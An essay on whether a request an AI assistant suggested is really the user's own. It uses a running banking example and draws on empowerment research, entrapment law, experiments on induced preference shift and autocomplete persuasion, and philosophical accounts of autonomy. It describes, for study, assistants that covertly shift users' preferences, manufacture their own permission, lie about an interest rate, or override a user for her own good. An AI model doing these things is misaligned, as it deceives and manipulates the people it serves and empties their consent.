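# Tests of Whether an AI-Influenced Request Is the User's Own

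## What it means for a prompted request to be the user's own

A prompted request is one that a user makes after an AI assistant has suggested it or framed the choice. Whether such a request is the user's own matters most when the assistant treats it as permission to do something it would otherwise hold back from doing.

Suppose Dana's assistant can read her bank statements and, with her agreement, move her money. Although Dana has not raised the subject, it proposes to pay each bill on the due date and put whatever is left at the end of each month into an account that she cannot draw on for a year. She replies, "Yes, set it up."

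### Empowerment and the override rule

Some researchers think an assistant should protect a person's options by default, because it seldom knows what the person wants. It can try to infer her goals from her behaviour, but it will go wrong if she acts inconsistently or if her real goal isn't among those it considers. It can instead try to increase her empowerment, a formal measure of how much she can affect what happens to her.

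Suppose Dana has $300 left at the end of the month and could spend it, save it, pay off a debt or lend it to her brother. In the simplest case, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct outcomes she can bring about, so four outcomes give her 2 bits. Once the $300 is in the locked account, only one outcome remains, which gives her 0 bits. An assistant whose only aim was her empowerment would therefore not move the money into that account.

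*AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) used the general definition of empowerment that Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed in 2005. If A stands for a person's actions, S for the state of the world some steps later, and H measures uncertainty, then her empowerment in the current state s is the largest value of H(S | s) − H(S | A, s) that any mix of her actions can produce. The subtraction removes variation that her actions don't cause. If Dana's bank ignored her instructions and picked one of the four outcomes at random, all four would still be possible, but her empowerment would be zero.

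In one experiment, a simulated person stood in the middle of a grid, surrounded by blocks that only the assistant could move. When the assistant inferred the person's goal from a list of two that didn't include the true one, the person reached the goal in 55% of trials. When the assistant instead raised the person's empowerment, the person reached it in 100%. With the true goal on the list, goal inference also reached 100% and took fewer steps. The case for empowerment is therefore strongest when an assistant knows little about what someone wants.

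Later work extended the idea to larger settings. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) compares a good assistant to a parent who equips a child to make decisions instead of fixing the best outcome in advance, and applies the method to a cooperative cooking game. In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to language models by training a coding assistant to write the predictable parts of a program and stop where the programmer has a real choice to make. In a study with 18 people, participants preferred it to a strong baseline 78% of the time, although it made 38% fewer suggestions.

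In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) replaced the count of reachable states with a count of goals, each weighted by how likely the person is to attain it given the mistakes she tends to make. Their objective also adds up the power of everyone affected and gives the most weight to those who have the least. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) illustrates the problem this addresses, which is that an assistant helping one person can widen that person's options while narrowing a bystander's.

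An early experiment showed that maximising a person's options can conflict with what the person wants. Du and colleagues had 20 people play a game of landing a spacecraft with help from an automated copilot. Adding an empowerment term to the copilot's training raised the rate of successful landings from 17% to 33%. But when the researchers gave that term too much weight, the copilot tended to override the player, who wanted to land, and hover instead, because a craft in the air can still reach more places than one on the ground.

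Dana may want the same kind of thing. People sign leases and lock up savings knowing that they will have fewer options afterwards, and sometimes for that reason. Dana may want the $300 out of reach because she knows she would spend it. An assistant that refused in order to keep her options open would be paternalistic, because it would put its own view of her good above her wish. *Positive Alignment* (2026) treats it as an open question when an AI system may resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of her long-term flourishing, and who has the standing to define flourishing.

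The natural fix is an override rule, under which the assistant gives up its default aim, such as keeping the user's options open, when the user asks it to. For example, the copilot lands when the pilot says to, and Dana's money goes into the locked account at Dana's request.

Heitzig and Potham reach a similar result without adding a separate rule. Their robot sometimes asks for confirmation before it obeys, especially if the action is irreversible. It does eventually obey, because a person whose orders never take effect cannot attain the goals behind them. In their example, the person errs in 10% of her choices and discounts the future slightly, and the best policy is to require one confirmation before obeying an order.

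### How an assistant can produce its own permission

That confirmation step guards against slips, but Dana's "yes" was not a slip, and she would probably repeat it if the assistant asked again. An override rule works as a safeguard only if the request comes from somewhere other than the assistant. The assistant may lock up Dana's money only if she asks, but it supplied the idea and wording of her request and chose the moment, so it produced its own permission.

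An assistant can change what users want without scheming to do so. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) showed how ordinary training objectives can reward a system for changing people's preferences. In its toy example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which would turn him into a believer. The first exposure scores −100 by his original preferences, and each further exposure scores +100 by his new ones. A system that maximises the sum of these scores, each based on Bob's preferences at the time, does best by converting him if the interaction lasts more than two steps. The paper argues that recommender systems trained on clicks optimise for roughly this kind of total.

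They then compared eight definitions of what an assistant should aim for when preferences can change. Each one either left room for undesirable influence or was so cautious that, in many settings, the best action was to do nothing. They argued that a designer needs to know which of a person's preferences should have "authority and legitimacy". An override rule that doesn't test the request gives that authority to the latest stated preference, however it came about.

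A better measure of empowerment would help only partly. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes that an assistant unsure of a person's preferences should preserve both her external options and her ability to revise her beliefs and values. That would count against a campaign to make Dana dependent on the assistant. But if this protection is a default, and the override rule lets a request switch off defaults, a prompted request can switch it off too.

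There is some evidence that people act on an assistant's words and later disown the result. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude and found users who sent messages it had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". For each kind of distortion the researchers looked for, fewer than one conversation in a thousand showed a severe potential for it. They mostly measured potential because a transcript seldom shows what a user values or does next. Users also gave a thumbs-up more often than average to the conversations flagged as moderate or severe, so approval at the time is weak evidence that a decision was the user's own.

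### Three questions about Dana's reply

We can know whether Dana made the request and whether it is good for her without knowing whether it is her own. The chat log shows whether she made it. Whether it is good for her depends on factors such as the interest rate, the late fees she will avoid and the chance that she will need the cash before the end of the year.

Whether a request is Dana's own is a separate question from whether it is good for her. She might have wanted for years to lock her savings away, and do it at a terrible rate, in which case the request would be a mistake but still hers. Or the assistant might wear her down with nightly reminders until she agreed to an excellent plan, which would be reason to doubt that the request was her own. Sharma and colleagues draw a related distinction between three ways a person can lose power in a situation: her beliefs are inaccurate, her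 value judgements are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. On their account, someone can be entirely authentic while badly misinformed.

An assistant that confuses these questions can go wrong in two ways. If it checks only that Dana made the request, it can manufacture the permission it needs. If it checks whether the request is good for her, it is again deciding what she may have, which is the paternalism the override rule was meant to remove. Asking whether the request is hers is meant to avoid both problems. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), on the ethics of social robots, argues that even a well-informed person has not consented if the decision was never truly hers.

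### Influence and self-government

A request can be the user's own even if somebody influenced it. A standard that ruled out all influence would exclude every prompted request by definition, and most unprompted ones too. Dana knows that fixed-term accounts exist because somebody once told her, and her views on thrift probably come partly from her parents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) observes that nobody governs herself without being subject to influences that she did not authorise.

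Many influences also give a person more control over her decision. If the assistant correctly tells Dana that she has paid four late fees this year, it changes what she wants by giving her a fact she cares about. Advice and teaching often work this way. Sharma and colleagues likewise do not treat a change in behaviour, or deference to someone else, as disempowering in itself. For example, they do not count a sailor as disempowered when she stops navigating by the stars because she has GPS, even though she has changed her habits and lost a skill.

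Dana also can't sort the harmless influences from the rest by noticing which ones felt like pressure. *Knowledge Isn't Power* describes hidden influence, in which people attribute their behaviour to their own motives when a technology has steered it. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) reviews research in which opinionated writing assistants shifted the views users expressed and the attitudes they held afterwards, and in which users saw some manipulative chatbot behaviours as ordinary help. So Dana could sincerely report that the decision felt like hers and be wrong, and asking her would influence her further.

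*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an assistant can weaken a user's control over her decisions: the system may come to make them, or it may shape them without her noticing. The paper lists delegating consequential choices as a warning sign, and Dana's reply plainly shows such delegation. The sign is useful but not conclusive, because people also delegate for good reasons of their own.

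Philosophers discuss the underlying issue as one of autonomy, or self-government. A self-governing person decides what to do on her own authority, and she can use that authority to delegate decisions. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a person who acts must treat her own judgement as authoritative, even if she judges only that she should follow somebody else's advice. Dana can therefore exercise her autonomy by letting an assistant run her finances. Autonomy also differs from empowerment, since governing oneself doesn't guarantee having more options later. Philosophers disagree about which influences undermine self-government and which are merely inputs to it.

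On present-attitude accounts, whether a person governs herself depends on how her motive fits with the rest of her outlook when she acts, not on where her attitudes came from. If Dana wants the arrangement, has no objection to wanting it, and it suits her plans and values, then she governs herself in asking for it. The best-known example is Harry Frankfurt's theory, which is based on what people want to want. Strictly applied, these accounts imply that even an addict is autonomous if she has no objection to her addiction or to what it moves her to do.

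In historical accounts, how the attitudes arose also matters. John Christman and others look at the reasoning behind a motive, and reasoning that someone else manipulated may not count as the person's own. Some philosophers add that a self-governing person must be able to respond to reasons.

Two versions of Dana illustrate the difference. The first had been thinking for a year about handing over her finances, and the assistant's proposal only prompted her to do it. The second had never considered it until the assistant picked an evening when she was worn out and upset about an overdraft, and described this plan and no other. Both are now equally content with the arrangement, and it fits equally well with everything else they want. On a present-attitude account, either both requests are Dana's own or neither is, while a historical account allows that only the first is.

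Most people will probably feel that the histories matter here, and the worry about assistants is largely about histories. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* calls the corresponding objection to present-attitude accounts the problem of origins: outside influence may have shaped the attitudes with which a person endorses her motives. A sufficiently persuasive assistant could give Dana both the wish and her approval of it. But every attitude has outside causes, so historical accounts must explain why only some of those causes spoil a decision. Merely declaring that certain influences interfere with a person's reasoning doesn't explain this.

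To decide whether Dana's reply gives it permission, an assistant would need a more definite test, and there are four candidates. Under the counterfactual test, the request is Dana's own if she would have made it without the assistant's suggestion. Under the reflective-endorsement test, it is her own if she would stand by it, or by the way it arose, after thinking it over. Under the alternatives test, it is her own if she still makes it after seeing the other options. Under the independent-reasons test, it is her own if she can give reasons for it that the assistant did not supply.

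## Would the user have asked without the suggestion?

The counterfactual test is whether Dana would have requested the locked account without the assistant's suggestion. It addresses the worry that an assistant can produce its own permission. If the assistant becomes more persuasive and more users say yes, it gains no extra permission under this test, because the additional requests would not have existed without its suggestions.

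The counterfactual test also needs no theory of the true self. It requires only a claim about what Dana would have done without the suggestion, whereas the philosophical accounts of autonomy require somebody to judge whether her motives fit together or whether the reasoning behind them was sound. Researchers routinely estimate what people would have done or how they would have fared under different conditions. In a drug trial, they give some patients a placebo to learn how many would have recovered without the drug. An assistant's operator can likewise withhold a suggestion from some users to learn how many would have made the request anyway.

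### Entrapment law

American criminal courts already use a test much like this one. A defendant can plead entrapment, meaning that government agents induced him to commit a crime he was not already disposed to commit. A well-known example is the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobson v. United States* (1992). Keith Jacobson, a Nebraska farmer, had legally bought two magazines of nude photographs of boys before Congress banned the receipt of sexually explicit images of children. Over the next two and a half years, two government agencies wrote to him through five fake organisations and a fake pen pal, and some of the letters urged him to resist censorship. He eventually ordered an illegal magazine from a catalogue the government had sent him.

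A jury convicted Jacobson, but the Supreme Court reversed the conviction by five votes to four. It held that the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that a defendant was disposed to commit the crime before agents first approached him. The majority accepted that Jacobson was willing by the time he placed the order. But by then he had received 26 months of mailings, and the government had not shown that his willingness was independent of them. The majority added that an entrapment defence would probably have failed if agents had simply offered him the material and he had promptly accepted.

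The judges disagreed about where the comparison should start. The majority started with the government's first contact, while the dissent, as the majority described it, treated the government's conduct before the actual offer as irrelevant. The same question arises if the assistant mentions Dana's late fees every week for six months and then proposes its plan. If we remove only the proposal, we may conclude that she would have asked within days, because the reminders had already persuaded her. If we also remove the reminders, we may conclude that she would never have asked. It seems right to start the comparison before the reminders, since otherwise an assistant could pass the test by persuading the user before it proposes anything.

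The starting point also affects what counts as evidence. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Entrapment*, a guide for prosecutors, notes that other crimes can help prove a defendant's disposition, but that *Jacobson* seems to cast doubt on using later ones. Similarly, if Dana told her brother last year that she wanted her savings out of reach, that is good evidence that the request is hers. Her satisfaction with the account three months from now is weaker evidence, because the assistant may have caused that too.

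A person can be disposed to do something without being about to do it. Someone who would gladly buy illegal drugs may never meet a seller, but if he buys them from an undercover agent, he cannot escape conviction by arguing that nobody else would have offered him any. In effect, the law asks whether he would have acted the same way if given a bare opportunity. That test is easier for the prosecution to meet than one that asks what he would have done if the agent had never appeared.

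In *People v. Barraza* (1979), the Supreme Court of California replaced the inquiry into the defendant's disposition with an objective test of whether the police conduct was likely to induce "a normally law-abiding person" to commit the offence. In a later case, the court explained that this approach focuses on the government's methods and does not allow a conviction when those methods fall below an acceptable standard.

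The two approaches can give opposite answers. If the assistant frightens Dana with invented stories about bank failures, but she had long planned to lock up her savings, her request passes a test of disposition while the assistant's conduct fails an objective one. If the assistant makes a mild, accurate proposal and Dana is unusually suggestible, the results may be reversed.

### How many requests depend on the suggestion

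Suppose the operator of Dana's assistant randomly divides 2,000 similar users into two groups of 1,000. The assistant suggests the locked account to everyone in the first group, and 300 of them ask for it. It doesn't mention the account to the second group, and 120 of them ask for it anyway. Because users were assigned to the groups at random, we can assume that about 120 people in the first group would also have asked without the suggestion.

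It is tempting to conclude that 180 of the 300 requests, or 60%, depended on the suggestion. That is correct if the suggestion put nobody off. But some people dislike being told what to do with their money and might have asked for the account only if the assistant had left them alone. The data don't reveal how many such people there are. These are the two extremes for the first group:

| When would the user ask? | If the suggestion puts nobody off | If it puts off all 120 who would have asked |
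|---|---:|---:|
| With or without the suggestion | 120 | 0 |
| Only with the suggestion | 180 | 300 |
| Only without the suggestion | 0 | 120 |
| In neither case | 700 | 580 |

Both columns fit the experiment, because in each, 300 people ask with the suggestion and 120 ask without it. If the suggestion deters *x* people who would otherwise have asked, the share of prompted requests that depend on it is (180 + *x*)/300. Since *x* can be anything from 0 to 120, the share lies between 60% and 100%. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls this share the probability of necessity, meaning the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a supposed cause, given that both occurred.

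The operator can't observe what any one person would do both with and without the suggestion, because each person either receives it or doesn't. If all we know about Dana is that she received the suggestion and asked, the probability that her request depended on it is at least 60%.

Knowing more about Dana can change the figure a great deal. Suppose 100 people in each group had already searched for fixed-term accounts. Of these, 90 ask with the suggestion and 81 ask without it, so if the suggestion puts nobody off, only 10% of their prompted requests depend on it. Of the other 900, 210 ask with the suggestion and 39 without it, so about 81% of their prompted requests depend on it. If Dana had searched for such accounts, her request would look much more like her own, even though the assistant said the same thing to everybody. The operator would still have to decide how high a probability is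 too high, because the counterfactual test doesn't set a threshold.

The result also depends on the baseline that the suggestion is compared with, which so far has been silence. Suppose a third group of 1,000 users instead sees a neutral mention, such as a menu line saying that fixed-term accounts are available, and 240 of them ask. Against that baseline, and again assuming that the suggestion puts nobody off, only 60 of the 300 requests, or 20%, depend on the suggestion. With the same users and the same suggestion, most of the requests now pass the test, whereas most failed when the baseline was silence.

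The comparison with silence measures the combined effect of raising the subject and recommending the account. The comparison with a neutral mention measures the effect of the recommendation alone. If the assistant should be free to tell users what exists but not to push them, the neutral mention is the better baseline. But an assistant that can choose which options to mention can influence people a good deal without pushing. In the example, a neutral mention doubles the number of requests compared with silence.

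Withholding suggestions at random has practical limits too. The operator has to decide how long to wait, because some users who didn't ask this month would have asked next year. Some users will also go without useful advice during the experiment. And if the assistant has spent months shaping its users' views about saving, withholding one suggestion will show only the added effect of that suggestion. To measure the whole effect, the operator would have to keep the assistant from influencing some users' views about saving from the beginning.

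### Formal versions of the test

Researchers have built the same comparison into the training of AI systems. Most of this work concerns recommender systems, which choose the posts or videos that people see. It usually compares how people's preferences change over time, rather than whether someone makes a particular request.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that people's preferences change anyway, so a system that tried to keep them fixed would also be making a mistake. The researchers defined natural preference shifts as the changes that would occur if a person had access to all the available content, could process it, and had full control over how her preferences developed. Nobody can collect data on such a person, so they approximated these shifts with the changes that would occur if a recommender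 chose what to show at random.

Their measure of unwanted influence compares two valuations of the same content. Let *x* be the item a user picks at a given moment, *u* her preferences at that moment under the system being tested, and *v* the preferences she would have had under the baseline. The products *x·u* and *x·v* are the item's value to someone with each set of preferences, and the measure is the expected value of *x·u* − *x·v*, summed over time. For example, if a user values a video at 9 but would have valued it at 2 under the baseline, that video contributes 7. A large total means that she likes what the system gives her mainly because the system has changed her preferences.

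They tested the idea on simulated users whose choices were more predictable when they held certain preferences, which gave a recommender a reason to push users towards those preferences. One recommender maximised long-run engagement, a second maximised engagement one step at a time, and a third aimed for long-run engagement but also had to do well by the users' initial and natural preferences. The table gives the average total value of the content by each standard.

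| Recommender | By current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step at a time | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term, with penalties | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The first recommender looks best when its content is judged by the preferences it has produced in users, but that content has negative value when judged by the preferences they would otherwise have had. The penalties reduced engagement by about 30% and removed most of the problem. The results were similar when Carroll and colleagues trained the system on a model of users learned from past choices, which matters because a real operator can't observe preferences directly.

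This shows that a system can learn to stay near a baseline, but it gives much less support to the claim that the baseline identifies a person's own preferences. The penalised system did well on measures that were part of its training, and the researchers designed the simulation so that manipulation would be rewarded. Random recommendations also shifted the simulated users' preferences, though in a different direction from the other systems. Being shown random items is also very different from knowing all the options and choosing freely. The researchers acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless systems, because no list of safe changes is likely to be complete.

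Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, tried to remove an AI system's incentive to change people. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is hard to say what we want it to be like and easy to manipulate it for the worse, as with a person's political beliefs. A path-specific objective gives a system credit for the effects of its actions except those that pass through the delicate part. The designer calculates this credit as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action.

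In their simplest example, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and the agent could push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person. An agent with a path-specific objective calculates the value of the short way as if the person were still standing there, which makes it worth nothing, so the agent takes the long way.

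If Dana's preferences were the delicate part, her assistant would get no credit for changing them to make her ask for things it could easily provide. It would have no reason to manufacture her permission, but it might still change her preferences by accident and then act on the result. In the ice-cream example, the agent likewise takes the short way if the person falls into the river for some other reason. A path-specific objective therefore restrains the assistant's motives, but an override rule would still need a test for the requests Dana makes.

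In the same paper's recommender experiment, for example, path-specific objectives slowed the drift in simulated users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. They didn't stop it, because these users grew more interested in whatever they saw. Even random recommendations caused some drift. The method is safe only if the effects a system isn't optimizing for are also harmless, which Farquhar and colleagues say is hard to prove.

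A designer can measure the total effect of suggestions on requests by withholding suggestions at random, but a path-specific objective also requires isolating the part of that effect that runs through the user's preferences. Beyond a single step, experiments alone cannot isolate it, so the designer must rely on a simulation or further assumptions.

*Constructive Alignment* allows an assistant some influence but sets a budget for it. At each moment *t*, the designer takes the preferences that a person is expected to have with the assistant and those that she would be expected to have under a baseline, and measures the distance between them, Δ(*t*). The bounded-influence constraint then sets two limits:

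Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(*T*) ≤ *B*, and Δ(*t*) ≤ δ at every step.

Here *B* is the total budget and δ is the most that the person's preferences may differ from the baseline at any one time. Suppose we measure Dana's wish to lock up her savings on a scale from 0 to 1, and the assistant raises it by 0.1 in the first week. If the difference lasts ten weeks, it uses 1.0 of the budget, even though the assistant did nothing after the first week. The paper presents δ as a limit on the speed of change, but δ also limits how far the assistant can ever move her, however slowly, because Δ measures the whole gap from the baseline.

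A budget allows for degrees of influence, but someone still has to choose the baseline. The paper suggests minimal intervention in some settings and, in education, a comparison with a human tutor. It acknowledges that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences are already developing in a harmful way, as in addiction. If Dana were sliding into compulsive gambling, an assistant that left her preferences on their existing course would stay within the budget but would not help her.

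### Why the user may not know

An operator with thousands of users can estimate the effect of a suggestion by comparing users who saw it with users who didn't. This is much more work than asking Dana whether she would have wanted the account anyway, but experiments on writing assistants suggest that her answer would be unreliable.

*Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Those helped by a biased AI assistant were twice as likely to write one that agreed with it, and significantly more likely to say afterwards that they shared its opinion.

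Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues went further in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in 2026. In the first, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote without help. A second saw suggestions of about 24 words as they typed, all favouring standardised tests, and could accept one by pressing a key. A third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing on their own.

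People who saw the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position, on a five-point scale, than people who wrote without help. The shift also appeared among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggested text. The list is a second baseline, which supplies the arguments without the experience of writing alongside the AI. Reading it had a smaller effect than seeing the suggestions, so the new arguments cannot explain the whole shift.

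The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote, so the researchers could see how much each person's opinion changed. The topics were the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms and fracking. The opinions of people who saw biased suggestions shifted towards the AI's position, while the control group's opinions didn't change.

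Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that roughly three-quarters of the participants who had help from the AI called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced". Most also completely disagreed that the assistant had influenced their thinking. Some of them may have been right. An average shift of half a point could mean that everyone moved a little, or that a quarter of the participants moved by two points and the rest not at all. But an assistant can't tell from one user's denial whether they were influenced, because people who haven't moved and people who have moved without noticing will give the same answer.

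The researchers also warned some people beforehand that the AI was biased and told others right afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

Warnings may work better in other settings. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT talked with 2,144 Americans and tried to change each person's mind about an economic question. Some first read that its training data leaned towards the political party they opposed. The chatbot was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. A warning that the AI favours the other side may put people on guard more than a general warning about bias does, and an open argument is easier to recognise as persuasion than a half-finished sentence.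 But someone who resists an assistant's influence still can't observe what she would have thought without it.

If Dana is asked what she would have done without the suggestion, she has to answer from her current point of view, which the suggestion may have helped to form. One possible explanation of the autocomplete results is that people infer their opinions from what they have just written. If Dana does the same, she may conclude from having asked for the account that she must have wanted it all along. The experiments weren't designed to establish which explanation is correct, and they measured only short-term changes. They also concerned public issues, and people may have firmer views about their own money. Still, the results give little reason to treat "I would have asked anyway" as proof.

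A record made before the suggestion is better evidence. Naaman told Science News that he turns to AI for help only after writing down his own thoughts, so that he knows the original idea was his. If Dana had written down her savings plans before the assistant raised the subject, the assistant could compare her request with those plans. This won't help with wishes she never had reason to write down.

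### Good advice and unnecessary lies

One objection is that the counterfactual test rejects requests that result from good advice. Suppose Dana doesn't know that fixed-term accounts exist. The assistant describes them accurately, she thinks about it for a week, and she asks for one. She would not have asked without the suggestion, so her request fails the test, even though the assistant only gave her a fact and let her decide. The test is most likely to wrongly fail a request when the assistant has told the user something new, which is often when an assistant is most useful.

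A defender of the test can reply that Dana could still have the account even if her request fails. Failing means only that her request does not by itself override the assistant's default. The assistant might wait a few days, or ask her to set up the transfer herself. This would be a nuisance with little benefit if she could easily reverse the decision. But when the money will be out of reach for a year, a short delay may be justified because it makes it harder for the assistant to authorise its own actions.

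Another reply is to change the baseline and ask whether Dana would have requested the account if she had learned the same facts from a leaflet at her bank. If so, the assistant contributed only information, and her request passes the test. This reply seems better to me in most cases, but it gives up part of the test's original appeal.

Before choosing the leaflet as the baseline, we have to decide that accurate information is an acceptable influence and pressure is not. The counterfactual test can then measure how much the pressure contributed, but we can't use it to decide which influences count as pressure. Comparing against a leaflet also misses the effect of the assistant's choice of subject. If the assistant tells Dana only about products that lock up her money, the selection may steer her even if each description is accurate.

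The test can also be too lenient, because it passes a request that the assistant obtained by deception if the user would have made the same request anyway. Suppose Dana had already decided to open a fixed-term account this month. Before she brings it up, the assistant recommends one and tells her it pays 8% interest, when it really pays 2%. She asks for it because of the 8%. The request passes because she would have made it for her own reasons without the assistant, even though she actually made it because of a lie.

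We could try to avoid this by describing the request more precisely. Dana would have asked for a fixed-term account, but perhaps not for this one, at this rate, on this day. But the more detail we include, the fewer requests will pass. If we include her exact words, almost every prompted request will fail, because she would have phrased it differently without the suggestion. A sensible description would include the features that matter to her, such as the interest rate and how long the money is locked away, so we need to know something about her priorities. Even this doesn't help if she would have chosen the same account at 2%.

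A defender could instead accept the result and say that the request is Dana's own but the lie is a separate wrong. In entrapment cases, the U.S. Supreme Court similarly allows undercover agents to trick people who are already disposed to commit a crime. But a criminal court is deciding whether a defendant is to blame, while Dana's assistant is deciding whether it has her permission. A trick may leave a willing criminal just as guilty, but a lie about the interest rate undermines the agreement the assistant wants to rely on. An assistant that used the counterfactual test would therefore need a separate rule against acting on requests it obtained by deception, even those the user would have made anyway.

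## Would the user endorse the request on reflection?

The counterfactual test can pass a request that the assistant obtained by lying and fail one that came from good advice. Dana would probably disagree with both results. If she learned of the lie, she would object to how the assistant got her to ask. She would later be grateful for the good advice.

Under the reflective-endorsement test, a request is Dana's own if she would stand by it after thinking it over. This test gives a more plausible answer in both cases. Dana can accept good advice and reject deception by her own standards, so nobody has to decide in advance which influences are acceptable.

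### Endorsing a desire

The test builds on Harry Frankfurt's distinction between levels of desire. A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something. For example, Dana may want both to spend her $300 on a concert and to save it. A higher-order desire is about her first-order desires, as when she wants to act on her desire to save. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, on Frankfurt's account, a person's highest-order desires about what should move her make up her point of view on her action. She governs herself when she acts on a desire she wants to be moved by.

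This explains how a request that restricts Dana's options can still be hers. If she asks for the locked account because she wants her thrift to outweigh her love of concerts, the request expresses her point of view, even though she would still enjoy the concert. If she buys the ticket while wishing she could stop herself, she is acting on a desire that is her own but conflicts with her point of view.

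The philosopher Gerald Dworkin proposed a similar account, in which a person must identify with her desires. In *Autonomy and Personal History*, Christman (1991) considered the two theories essentially the same and thought they had the same problems. Dworkin later revised his account.

It isn't obvious what identifying with a desire involves. Dana might approve of her wish to save only because she has a further desire to be thrifty. Or she might approve because she judges that saving is worthwhile, which is closer to the philosopher Gary Watson's view. The difference matters when she reflects, because learning the true interest rate could overturn her judgement that the account is worthwhile, while her desire to be thrifty might persist whatever she learned.

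Manipulation is a more serious problem. Christman pointed out that conditioning could give someone a coherent set of desires, or even a whole way of life, that came entirely from outside. Suppose the assistant spends a year praising thrift, until Dana wants to save, approves of wanting to, and plans her life around it. Her desires agree at every level because the assistant shaped them all. We could also require her to endorse her approval, but we would need a reason to trust that endorsement too.

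### Endorsing how the desire arose

Christman's solution was to consider the person's attitude to the process that produced her desire. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes his conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. In simpler words, they are:

1. She did not resist the development of the desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
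2. Her lack of resistance did not come about under the influence of factors that inhibit self-reflection.
3. Her reflection is at least minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

In one version of the case, Dana heard about only one plan, on an evening when she was worn out and upset. She didn't resist, but she also didn't notice the assistant's timing or its silence about other plans. The first condition therefore depends on whether she would have resisted if she had noticed. The second condition excludes the judgment she would have made while exhausted, because if she was too tired to question anything, her lack of resistance doesn't show that she accepted the process.

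Christman's requirement of minimal rationality was only that a person's beliefs contain no obvious contradictions and that her preferences not run in a circle. Dana would fail if she preferred the locked account to an ordinary one, the ordinary account to paying off her debt, and paying off her debt to the locked account. She would not fail merely for holding a false belief, such as that the account pays 8%.

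The first condition can still detect the lie, but only if we imagine that Dana knows more than she really does. If she pays close attention but sees only that the assistant is recommending an account, she has nothing to resist. She will object if she also sees that it made up the figure. So to use this test against deception, we have to specify which facts about the process she would learn.

Christman's conditions don't rule out any method of persuasion in advance. He argued that, for any process we might think destroys autonomy, we can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form her choices that way. Dana might tell the assistant to nag her every night because she knows she puts things off. The nagging would be part of how she runs her own life, but the same messages would cast doubt on a request from someone who had never agreed to them. A rule based only on the assistant's conduct would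 have trouble distinguishing these two users.

But a person can endorse a desire and still object to how she came to have it. *Defending Historical Autonomy* (Christman 1993), a reply to Mele, gives the example of someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates her old teacher's methods. It would be odd to conclude that her love of playing isn't hers. Yet she might fail the first condition, because she might well have resisted as a child if she had noticed how the teacher was treating her. Likewise, Dana may resent six months of reminders about late fees and still be glad to have the account.

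Conversely, Dana may think the assistant advised her fairly but decide, after a few days, that the account isn't for her. An assistant that checked only her view of the process would go ahead anyway. A request should count as permission only if Dana still stands by it. If she does, her view of the process is evidence of how far to trust that endorsement.

Christman later offered a way to handle the piano case in a book that, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, makes autonomy depend on whether reflection would leave a person alienated from some part of her life. To be alienated is to feel constrained by a trait and firmly want to repudiate it. The piano player passes because she resents the teacher without wanting to give up the piano. Dana passes if she resents only the reminders, and fails if learning how they influenced her makes her want to be rid of the account.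 However, if the assistant has also taught her to be grateful for its reminders, she won't feel alienated.

Mele objected that a good history is not enough. He noted that Christman's rationality condition applied only to past reflection, real or imagined, on how the desire developed. Suppose Dana's wish to save developed sensibly last year, but she is delirious with fever tonight when she tells the assistant to lock up every dollar. Her present state gives us reason to doubt the request, even though the wish has a good history. Christman wrote to Mele that he wanted to require minimal rationality in the present too, which Mele thought was a promising step.

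Mele also doubted that every conflicting desire matters. He described a sprinter who hears a shout at the starting line and briefly wants not to run, but runs anyway because spectators have played pranks on her before and her policy is to ignore such shouts. He saw no loss of autonomy in this. There might be a loss if she judged it best not to run but couldn't control her desire to start. Similarly, brief reluctance as Dana confirms the transfer need not count against her request, but a considered judgement that she should keep the cash would.

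### Actual and hypothetical reflection

Dana can meet Christman's first condition without ever reflecting, as long as she would not have objected if she had reflected. A stricter test would accept only requests that the user has actually thought over.

If the test requires the user to actually reflect, the assistant can observe the result. It could wait a week before setting up the transfer and act only if Dana confirms. But people make most requests without much deliberation, and many of these are plainly their own. Waiting a week makes sense before locking up money for a year, but it would be absurd before paying a $12 bill.

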